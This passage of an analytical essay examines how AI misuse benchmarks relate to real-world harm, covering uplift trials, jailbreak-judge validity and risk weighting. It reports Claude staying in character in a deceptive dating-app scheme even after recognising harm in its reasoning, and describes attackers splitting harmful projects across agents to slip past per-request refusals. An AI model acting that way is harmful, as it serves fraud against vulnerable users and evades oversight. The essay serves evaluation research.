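| Public chat logs | Sexual content and other overt, low-cost requests | Rare disasters, organised crime, requests that look innocent |
| Enforcement reports | State-linked operations, large scams, novel attacks | Harassment, self-harm, small-scale offenders |
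| Incident databases | Sudden, newsworthy harms and embarrassing chatbot errors | Undetected misuse, gradual harms such as dependence |

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge the last of these biases. In their data, sexualisation is the most common specific type of harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, but they warn against concluding that it outweighs dependence or subtle persuasion. Those harms build up in private and rarely produce an event a journalist could report.

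Sexual content and sexual exploitation are prominent in two records with quite different biases, so bias alone is unlikely to explain their prominence. Benchmark makers have good reasons to leave out the details, as Souly and colleagues did for sexual abuse, but a list with few such requests will not resemble actual misuse. Fraud dominates the enforcement reports but doesn't stand out in the other two records, probably because moderation filters miss it and victims don't know that a chatbot was involved.

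Weapons of mass destruction hardly appear in any of the records, apart from the ambiguous biology cases. A benchmark like AILuminate, which has as many requests about these weapons as about defamation, therefore has far too many if the aim is to match the misuse people attempt. The records are very little help in judging whether that number is too high for the expected damage, because they would look much the same whether the risk of a catastrophe this decade was one in a hundred or one in a million.

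### Harm that no single request reveals

All the benchmarks compared here contain mostly single requests, and a model passes or fails on each one separately. Some of the most serious operations would look harmless in this format.

The network of dating apps is the clearest example. A studio in China built more than 20 apps and filled them with over 4,700 AI personas, but advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people, with an average of no more than about 94 messages per person. Users had to pay to keep chatting. Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion or role-playing app, and that neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any exchange. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

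Automated agents can divide a harmful project even more finely. One espionage group had a lead AI agent break its work into pieces and give them to many other agents, which worked in parallel. The group also saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, so a new session could continue where the last one stopped. An agent given one small piece may have little evidence of the project's purpose.

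The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to the danger. Guru and colleagues gave their maximum risk score of 100 to a group that had broken into government and infrastructure systems in several countries. The group used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human involvement. A list with a separate request for each technique would not capture this automation.

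Operations can also extend across accounts and companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages. The dating network used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to produce pictures. Each model could score very well on a benchmark and still contribute to the same fraud. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian scammers began with a lead from WhatsApp, which had evidence that no ChatGPT conversation would have contained.

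Adding these ordinary requests to a benchmark and expecting models to refuse them would not work. If one in a million requests to format a spreadsheet came from a propagandist, refusing them all would block 999,999 requests from other people for each one from a propagandist. Companies can only deal with this kind of misuse by looking at the whole account or at who the customer is. Anthropic similarly considers verified access necessary for advanced biology, because no filter can reliably infer a scientist's intent.

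A single refusal can still help expose a larger operation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Investigators followed up on the block and discovered a platform that served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. If the request had gone through, they might not have had a lead.

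Benchmarks made of whole conversations could cover part of the remaining gap. In a few of the sampled dating-app conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including in some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. These benchmarks could test whether a model changes its behavior at such points, even if the user never makes a harmful request.

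## Whether the answers would help anyone do harm

A harmful answer matters only if someone can do more damage with it than without it, so even a benchmark whose requests exactly matched real misuse would show little about danger. The simplest measure of this uplift is a person's chance of succeeding with the model's help minus the same person's chance of succeeding with whatever else is available.

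Some invented numbers show how far uplift can depart from alarming wording:

| Request | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a nuclear weapon works, from someone who announces a wish to use one | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0 points |
| A threatening letter | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Why a routine laboratory step keeps failing, from someone halfway through a dangerous project | 10% | 16% | 6 points |

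The laboratory question adds the most risk, even though it contains nothing that a judge model would flag. The nuclear request sounds by far the worst, but it adds less risk because the person has no uranium, with or without an answer.

Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, which can mislead when success is rare. A model that raises someone's chance of success from one in a million to four in a million quadruples it, but adds only three successes per million attempts. An increase from 20% to 30% is a ratio of only 1.5, but it adds one success for every ten attempts.

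A model's measured uplift also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a person would succeed 2% of the time with a search engine, 5% with a free downloadable model and 6% with a new commercial one. The commercial model's uplift is four percentage points over the search engine but only one over the free model. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, compare it with the tools of 2023. A fixed baseline makes sense for tracking how far AI has moved the risk, since otherwise each release would look like a tiny step from the last. But today's free tools are the better comparison for deciding whether one more refusal would stop anybody.

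### Answers that look harmful but do not work

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model's answers would help someone do harm, because it measures only how often the model refuses. It doesn't measure whether the answers were correct, whether the person could act on them, or whether they contained anything the person couldn't easily have found elsewhere. Two models that each answer 10% of a benchmark's items get the same score, even if one gives working instructions and the other gives confident but wrong ones.

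Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, suspected that researchers often count nonsense of this kind as a successful jailbreak. They describe a loop in which one model makes up harmful-sounding content and a judge model accepts it. To separate knowledge from tone, they wrote questions without jailbreaks that require real knowledge of the harmful subject. How often a model was jailbroken did not match how much it knew, and judge models tended to base their verdicts on toxic language.

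*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges accept wrong answers as successful jailbreaks. It used 154 deliberately wrong answers that models had given instead of refusing. An ideal judge would reject all of them. A plain judge model accepted 57.8%, and giving it web search lowered this only to 57.1%. StrongREJECT's scoring method accepted 95.5%. Nobody checked each answer separately, so a few may have been correct by accident, but that could hardly explain a rate of 95.5%.

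Wu and colleagues' own method, SEAV, breaks an answer into steps, looks up each step on the web and checks whether the order makes sense. A judge model then rates whether someone could follow the procedure. SEAV accepted 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers, the best result in the comparison but still a high error rate. On three of the four benchmarks, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the answers that earlier evaluations had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

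A procedure can consist entirely of true statements and still be impossible to carry out because its steps are in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues tested whether judging methods detect this, using 137 how-to procedures based on wikiHow articles, which they rearranged so that at least one step came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT's method changed its verdict on 1.5% of the procedures it had accepted in their correct order, and SEAV changed its verdict on 61%. The judge with web search changed its verdict on 82%, but it had accepted only 60 of the 137 procedures in their correct order, compared with 136 for SEAV.

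SEAV is probably biased toward well-known procedures, because it counts a step as valid when web sources support it. A correct step that no public source describes would tend to fail the check, even though it might provide the most uplift.

A model that tries to help with a crime but gives wrong answers has still broken its developer's policy, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and a more capable successor that complies as readily might give correct ones. But a failure rate that counts wrong answers measures the model's willingness to help, and readers can easily mistake it for a measure of danger.

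### A score for usability and novelty

*SciHazard*, the benchmark of scientific requests, tries to put a number on what a refusal rate leaves out. It scores each answer with a formula:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the hazard level of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E is how usable the answer is, and N is how much risk the answer adds beyond what is already public. E and N each range from 1 to 4, so the last part of the formula ranges from 1/4 to 1.

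For a request with a hazard level of 4, a fairly usable answer (E = 3) that adds a little to public knowledge (N = 2) scores 4 × 1 × 5/8, or 2.5. An answer made up of useless generalities (E = 1, N = 1) scores 4 × 1 × 2/8, or 1, and a refusal scores 0.

To rate usability, a language model lists ten things a workable answer would contain and marks those the plan would fail without. An answer that lacks one of these starts with a low rating, but a second model reviews the evidence and makes the final decision. To rate novelty, the system extracts up to ten technical claims from the answer and searches for each one on the web and in specialist databases. It then rates how hard each claim is to find and how hard it would be to combine the scattered sources. The reviewing model can give a high rating even when every claim is public, if the answer is the first to assemble them into a working plan.

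The formula improves on counting refusals, but adding E and N is an odd choice. For a request at hazard level 4, a new but unusable answer (E = 1, N = 4) scores 2.5, and so does a fully usable answer that any search engine would have returned (E = 4, N = 1), though neither gives much uplift. Multiplying the two ratings, on scales that start at zero, would come closer to the definition.

Splitting the question into parts seems to help people agree. Three doctoral candidates each rated answers to 173 requests, taking almost an hour and a half per answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.81 on usability and 0.77 on novelty, but only 0.57 when they gave a single rating for overall harm. The search procedure also helps the judge models agree with the experts. When the researchers simply asked three models to rate novelty, the models' agreement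 with the experts was between 0.31 and 0.41 on a similar scale. With the procedure, it was between 0.55 and 0.74.

However, no judge model can determine what is new to a given person. N compares an answer with the public record, whereas uplift depends on who is asking. An explanation that saved a beginner a month would teach a virologist nothing, and the beginner might be unable to use a detail that the virologist was missing. The experts' agreement doesn't resolve this, because they too rated answers without knowing who would use them. Claims that a model has made up are also hard to find on the web, so they could pass for new knowledge unless the usability check catches them.

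### Novices in a laboratory

A trial can measure uplift directly by giving a model to some people and withholding it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

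The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

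The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the uplift as defined above was minus 1.4 percentage points. With only nine successes in total, this result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

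The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large average effect therefore looks unlikely for these models and these users, but they warn against treating the figure as a worst case.

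Tests of knowledge had suggested a larger effect than the trial found. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing laboratory work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things.

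Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA at a computer before assembling them at the bench. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right pieces, yet only 12 finished the task, apparently because the rest lacked bench skills. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are assumed to have had a workable plan.

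The models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The low uplift may therefore have been partly due to the limitations of 2025 models. Better advice would not necessarily give every novice a 41% chance, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, inexperience offers less protection than people hope. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at the cell culture task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder for beginners.

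### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much larger effect with models of the same generation (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Their participants answered difficult biology questions and did coding tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with models and working with the internet alone. Another 47 had scientific training and programming experience but little or no experience with complex biological experiments, and each typically did one task under one of the two conditions.

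Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure appears to be an odds ratio; the ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models averaged 27.7%, novices without them averaged 5.1%, and experts with only the internet averaged 22.2%.

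The two trials' results are compatible. Participants in the computer-based trial had to produce answers, which a language model can do for them. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them, so a participant could do well by copying a good response. The other trial required living cell cultures, which participants couldn't copy from a chat window. The larger effect is also less certain than its interval suggests, because ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work.

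Almost 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly work. The participants' technical questions may also have contained little that would trigger the safeguards. If so, a developer's model could refuse overtly harmful requests at a very high rate and still provide this kind of help.

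### Trained biologists and newer models

Most earlier trials, such as those from 2023 and 2024 that Hong and colleagues cite, tested planning or information retrieval with models that are now obsolete. The two 2026 trials are also becoming outdated, because they tested models from mid-2025. Since then, Anthropic alone has introduced Claude Mythos Preview and three versions of its Fable and Mythos models, most recently in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

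Anthropic's own trials are more recent, but they are small and assess only written plans. For the April system card on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview, without its safeguards, made an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

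Nobody in the trial produced a working protocol, and even the best had two fatal errors. Measured as a difference in the chance of success, uplift was therefore zero, even though the protocols had clearly improved. Several generations of models could each remove more errors without any measured uplift, and then the next small improvement could increase it sharply. Counting errors gives earlier warning than counting successes, provided that the remaining errors are not much harder to remove.

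The evidence for Mythos 5.2 is less direct. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card, in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. These are opinions about what would have happened, and people who have just relied on a tool may overestimate how much they needed it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model seems to have saved weeks of work on plans that graders did not expect to succeed.

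Developers have to make decisions on this sort of evidence. In its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The randomised trials of 2025 models can't confirm or refute either judgement.

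Even a precise measurement of uplift on laboratory tasks would leave the effect on real attacks unclear. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected obstacles that the trial did not test. For example, the trial did not test whether people could obtain a laboratory and materials, because Hong and colleagues supplied both.

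### How much is known about the stock examples

None of these trials used the familiar requests about bombs, identity theft or illegal drugs. The belief that answering such requests provides little uplift is based mostly on the answers being public.

The HarmBench researcher searched Google for answers to a small sample of AdvBench requests and found them for half. This is the closest thing to a measurement of whether the answers would help anyone do harm, but it tested only whether an answer was available, not whether the model's answer would help a person more than the web page would.

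Public availability is still fairly strong evidence that an answer adds little risk when the request asks for a single fact. It is much weaker evidence when the request asks the model to do some work, because the chance of success on one attempt doesn't account for how many attempts a person can make. Suppose a fraudster can write ten scam messages a day by hand or send a thousand with a model, and one message in a thousand succeeds either way. The uplift per message is zero, but the fraudster goes from about one victim every hundred days to about one a day.

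Answering stock requests about fraud may therefore help a criminal considerably, even though everyone knows how the crime works, while explaining the principles of bomb-making probably helps very little.

### Public information can still be uplift

More generally, an answer may help someone do harm even if all the information in it is already public. A person may fail because the relevant facts are spread over many papers, because they don't understand the papers, or because they can't tell which step went wrong. A model that gathers the facts, explains them and troubleshoots could raise that person's chance of success.

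The experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic consistently praised its ability to compress weeks of reading across different fields into one session. More than one concluded that it helps users most in the fields they know least, although one cautioned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field. The typical expert rated its uplift 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time. None gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights that few specialists could provide.

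In Zhang and colleagues' trial, one long virology task was an exception, with novices who had models doing no better than the others (53% against 58%). Both groups had received the key scientific paper for that task, which Zhang and colleagues suspect removed the advantage. If they are right, much of the models' help on other tasks may have come from finding the right source. This evidence is weak because the participants' instructions were missing a section by mistake and models refused some of the requests. The researchers also estimated that access to a model raised by 37 percentage points the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error, though the interval runs from about 6 to 67.

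The argument has limits, since a model can also waste a person's time. Graders of the Mythos Preview plans saw the model sometimes elaborate an unworkable idea without questioning it, and the 2025 novices lost weeks to wrong advice about DNA. Beginners, who gain the most from a good explanation, are also the least able to recognise a bad one. Whether a model provides dangerous uplift by gathering public information therefore depends on how often it is right, which has been changing quickly.

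Benchmark makers can reasonably drop a request for a simple fact because the answer is public, but that is a poor reason to drop requests to combine sources or diagnose a failure. They can't run a trial for every item. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory to test five tasks, and the results were inconclusive. It would take less work to ask a specialist in each field what a determined beginner would still be missing after a day of searching, and to write the requests about that.

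## How items are counted and how they could be weighted by risk

A benchmark's overall score is usually an average over its items. If every item counts equally, a category with 100 items affects the score four times as much as a category with 25. Benchmark makers therefore set each harm's weight when they choose how many requests to write about it, whether or not they are thinking about risk.

### What an average over HarmBench weighs

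Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, introduced a public leaderboard at Stanford University that combines five older benchmarks, one of which is HarmBench. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* analysed 398 of HarmBench's 400 text items, using the results available in June 2026, and gives the number in each category:

| Category | Items | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 25% |
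| Cybercrime | 67 | 17% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 16% |
| Illegal activities | 63 | 16% |
| Chemical or biological harm | 56 | 14% |
| Harassment | 25 | 6% |
| General harm | 22 | 6% |

Suppose one model reproduces copyrighted text for 40 of the copyright items, another helps with 40 of the chemical and biological items, and each refuses everything else. Both models pass 358 of 398 items and score 89.9%, although the second has helped with 71% of the requests in what is probably the most dangerous category.

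The item counts come from the design of the test. Mazeika and colleagues included 200 standard items, 100 with an attached document and 100 about copyright. They graded the copyright items with a separate program that checks for protected text. They chose the seven categories to reflect regulators' concerns and high-profile lawsuits against AI companies, and the lawsuits probably explain why copyright is among them. But the lawsuits don't explain why copyright should count nearly twice as much as chemical and biological harm.

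Some categories also measure more than one thing. The full name of the chemical and biological category includes drugs, so weapons account for less than 14% of the score. In the copyright category, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models failed more often, and they suspect that smaller models can't reproduce the text. If so, a small model can do well on a quarter of the benchmark because it has memorised less.

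### Equal shares are also a choice

A common alternative is to give every category the same weight. On HarmBench, this would mean averaging the refusal rates for the seven categories. The model with the copyright problem would then score 94.3%, and the model with the chemical and biological problem would score 89.8%. That order seems right, but it is partly luck, since the second model loses more points because its 40 failures fall in a smaller category. Similarly, one failure in the general category would lower the score as much as four or five copyright failures.

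Many benchmark makers write the same number of items for each category, which gives the categories equal weight. *AgentHarm* (2024), which tests AI agents that can use software tools, has ten basic tasks in each of 11 categories. Copyright and terrorism are two of the 11, so each makes up 9% of the benchmark.

AILuminate's confidential set has 1,000 requests per category, but some categories are much broader than others. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the non-violent crimes category covers six groups of offences: personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and computer crimes. If the requests are spread evenly over these groups, financial crimes such as fraud and money laundering get about 167 requests, or 1.4% of the total. Defamation gets 8.3% because it has its own category. These shares match attempted misuse poorly, since fraud is one of the most prominent kinds of misuse in AI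 companies' reports on banned accounts. There is no obvious reason to think they match expected damage either.

### Averages of averages

The overall HELM Safety score adds another layer of weighting because it is the mean of five benchmark scores, so each benchmark counts for a fifth regardless of its size. One of the five, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about social bias, and another partly tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Kaiyom and colleagues list 100 items for SimpleSafetyTests and 58,492 for BBQ, so if a model answered every item, one SimpleSafetyTests item would count as much as about 585 BBQ questions.

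The chemical and biological items make up 14% of HarmBench and therefore 2.8% of the overall score. A model that helped with all 56 and did perfectly on everything else would score 0.97 out of 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 0.97 overall in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The same table shows how averaging can hide a low score on one benchmark. Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5, but its overall score was 0.84, compared with 0.98 for GPT-5, because it scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four benchmarks. These models are now old, but averaging would have the same effect on newer models' scores.

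The average score also becomes less meaningful as the number of ambiguous answers grows, according to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026). The paper reports that HELM-style tests use the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 as AIR-Bench 2024 and average the scores. A model that gives 100 ambiguous answers then gets the same score as a model that refuses 50 requests and fully helps with the other 50. The meaning of 0.5 differs between benchmarks. HarmBench uses it for answers that neither comply nor explicitly refuse, while SimpleSafetyTests uses it for answers that might be unsafe.

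### How rare severity ratings are

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that most don't try to measure risk. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, and 81% test only risks that their makers defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

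Yu and colleagues searched for work on bias, privacy and robustness as well as harmful requests. They stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, and they describe their counts as indicative. The true share of harmful-request benchmarks with justified severity levels could easily be double or half of 14 in 210, but it would still be small.

### Correcting for prevalence

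Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction, which is to multiply the failure rate in each category by how common that kind of request is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

To illustrate it, they combined refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 with prevalence figures from *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the chat collection. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, refused 80.6% of the requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence and extremism. The two rates are similar, but sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat and violence only 0.79%. The calculation for sexual content is 0.194 × 0.0593, or about 0.0115, and for violence it is 0.152 × 0.0079, or about 0.0012. In 10,000 ordinary messages, one would therefore expect about 115 failures on sexual content and 12 on violence. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. A table in the main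 text swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results.)

Yu and colleagues write that this correction preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but it doesn't have to be true of the total. Two other models in their appendix show why:

| | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, self-harm | 97.8% | 90.0% |
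| Refusal rate, hate | 91.0% | 82.2% |
| Refusal rate, sexual content | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Refusal rate, violence and extremism | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Simple average | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Expected failures per 10,000 messages | 200 | 137 |

Claude 3 Opus has a higher average than Llama 3 8B and refused more often in three of the four categories. But after the correction, it has 46% more expected failures, and 93% of them involve sexual content.

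Claude 3 Opus was probably not the more dangerous of the two. Many requests for sexual content are presumably for fiction that harms nobody, and some developers deliberately allow it. If benchmark makers weighted their results by prevalence alone, the total would mostly measure how strictly a model limits sexual content.

The prevalence figures are also rough because they measure the share of WildChat that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, and a flag doesn't prove that anyone made a harmful request. A different filter, Detoxify, flagged 4.81% of the collection as sexually explicit and 0.46% as threats. Its categories don't match OpenAI's exactly, but both filters flagged sexual content roughly ten times as often as threats or violence. This supports Yu and colleagues' modest claim that even coarse prevalence figures change how a benchmark should be read.

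The correction also relies on the assumption that a model fails as often on real messages as on AIR-Bench's requests in the same category. Nobody has checked this for the four categories. A model may refuse more of the real requests if they are cruder than the benchmark's, or fewer if they are subtler.

The number of requests also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on American teenagers' mental health and combined its results with estimates of each product's audience. On scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The audience figures are rough and the frequency of use is an assumption, so the factor of 14 is only illustrative.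 A regulator might reasonably care about the total burden, but a school choosing between the two products should care about the failure rate per request.

### Adding uplift and severity

To estimate damage, one also has to include uplift and severity. For a whole benchmark, the calculation is:

expected damage = sum over categories of (requests × failure rate × uplift × severity)

The numbers in this example are invented, with uplift given as an increase in the chance of success:

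| | Requests | Failure rate | Uplift | Severity | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fraud | 10,000 | 5% | 0.01 | 1 | 5 |
| Rare catastrophe | 2 | 5% | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Rare catastrophe, uplift a hundred times smaller | 2 | 5% | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Two requests about a catastrophe do 20 times as much expected damage as 10,000 requests about fraud if the uplift is one in 1,000. If the uplift is one in 100,000, the fraud requests do five times as much expected damage as the catastrophe requests. The expected damage is equal at an uplift of one in 20,000.

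The same uncertainty can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose Model P fails on 5% of fraud requests and 1% of catastrophic ones, while Model Q fails on 1% of fraud requests and 5% of catastrophic ones. With the larger uplift, the expected damage is 25 for Model P and 101 for Model Q. With the smaller uplift, it is 5.2 for Model P and 2 for Model Q. A simple average over the two categories gives both models a failure rate of 3%.

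A benchmark maker could use the formula without changing the number of items in each category. A benchmark measures only the failure rate, and the other three factors multiply into a weight that determines how much each category's rate contributes to the total. Extra items make the measured failure rate more precise without changing that weight. In most current benchmarks, the number of items also sets the weight, so HarmBench's 100 copyright items increase copyright's weight in the total as well as the precision of its failure rate.

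The formula is still too simple, partly because it has only one number for uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. A model can raise the chance that an attack succeeds, let an attacker launch more attacks, or make larger and better-defended targets reachable. Only the higher chance of success fits neatly into the uplift column. Including the additional attacks would require counting attacks as well as requests, and reaching those targets would increase the severity.

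The formula also uses the failure rate for a single request, but a determined person will try again. If a model fails on 5% of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but a low failure rate still offers less protection against a few persistent attackers than against many casual ones.

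### The damage model in a safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, deal with persistence by measuring time. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm, and it includes a model of expected damage with these inputs:

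- the number of serious attempts per year
- the damage from each success
- how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt
- the chance of success for a given amount of time, without the AI model
- the same chance with an AI model that has no safeguards
- how many harmful requests a novice would make per day
- how much time the safeguards cost a person who wants those requests answered

The output is the expected yearly damage with the safeguarded AI model minus the expected yearly damage if nobody had released it. The developer can compare this figure with a limit set in advance, such as a number of deaths or an amount of money.

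A list of harmful requests is still necessary, but it has a smaller role than in a typical benchmark. Specialists write requests that represent the route to harm, and testers try to get useful answers to them. The testers' results supply only the last input, which is how much time the safeguards add. Experts estimate most of the other inputs, partly from tests of what the AI model can do. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

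It also works for only one route to harm at a time, and it suits slow projects because it counts only attempts that take more than two weeks. It therefore couldn't replace a general benchmark, where many requests are for something a person could use the same day.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

The most serious objection to weighting by risk is that the most important values are unknown. In the invented example, the result depended on whether the uplift for a catastrophe was above or below one in 20,000. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was far too small to settle this, because even a perfect trial would need tens of thousands of people to detect an effect that small.

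Yu and colleagues' only worked example in money shows that rare, large losses cause trouble even for a fairly well-documented harm. They estimated what copyright violations might cost a company with about 1,000 daily users:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million |
| Share that use a known jailbreak pattern | about 1% |
| Failure rate of GPT-4 Turbo on copyright items in HarmBench | 0.6% |
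| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Damages per case | $31,591 |

They round each factor to roughly a power of ten and estimate about $10,000 a year. They acknowledge having no figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, and use the share of all jailbreaks instead.

The figure for damages is a bigger problem because it is the midpoint of 202 court awards on a logarithmic scale. That is roughly a typical award, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If the logarithms of the awards followed a bell curve, about 95% of the awards would lie between $345 and $2.9 million. The average would then be about 13 times the midpoint, because a few enormous awards pull it up, and the expected cost would be well over $100,000 a year. The choice of average could change the estimate this much even for a harm with court records, and there is no comparable set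 of past cases for AI-assisted biological attacks. The result also measures the company's legal liability, which may be very different from the damage to the people whose work was copied.

Rating scales don't require such figures, but the result depends on how much worse each level is than the one below, as it did for Chen and colleagues' expected harm. The formula in *SciHazard* has the same problem. Suppose one model answers a single request at level 5 and another answers two at level 3, with equally useful answers. Adding the levels makes the second model worse, by 6 to 5. If each level stood for ten times the damage of the one below, the first model would be 50 times worse. The ratings only rank requests by severity, so we can't use them to decide which result is right.

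There are two reasonable ways around this. One is to decide openly how much each level should count. For their mental-health benchmark, Yu and colleagues used expert judgement to convert the levels of a clinical scale from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top level counts ten times as much as level 1 instead of three times. Other experts might choose different values, but they can at least see the ones used here.

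The other option is to report how many answers reach each severity level, without multiplying. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) does this for AI agents, grading the actions an agent takes under attack. One defence reduced the pass-or-fail attack success rate to zero, but one run, 2% of the total, still reached severity level 4. A single run is too little evidence to estimate how often the defence fails, but a developer would probably want to investigate it.

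A third objection is false precision. A total like 101 looks like a measurement even if most of the inputs are guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking experts for ranges, then repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from them. This gives a range of possible damage instead of one number.

This helps, but an average taken from the range can still mislead. If the two uplift values in the invented example are equally likely, the expected damage from the catastrophe is 50.5, about ten times the damage from fraud, but there is also a 50% chance that fraud does more damage. Someone deciding where to spend money should see both figures.

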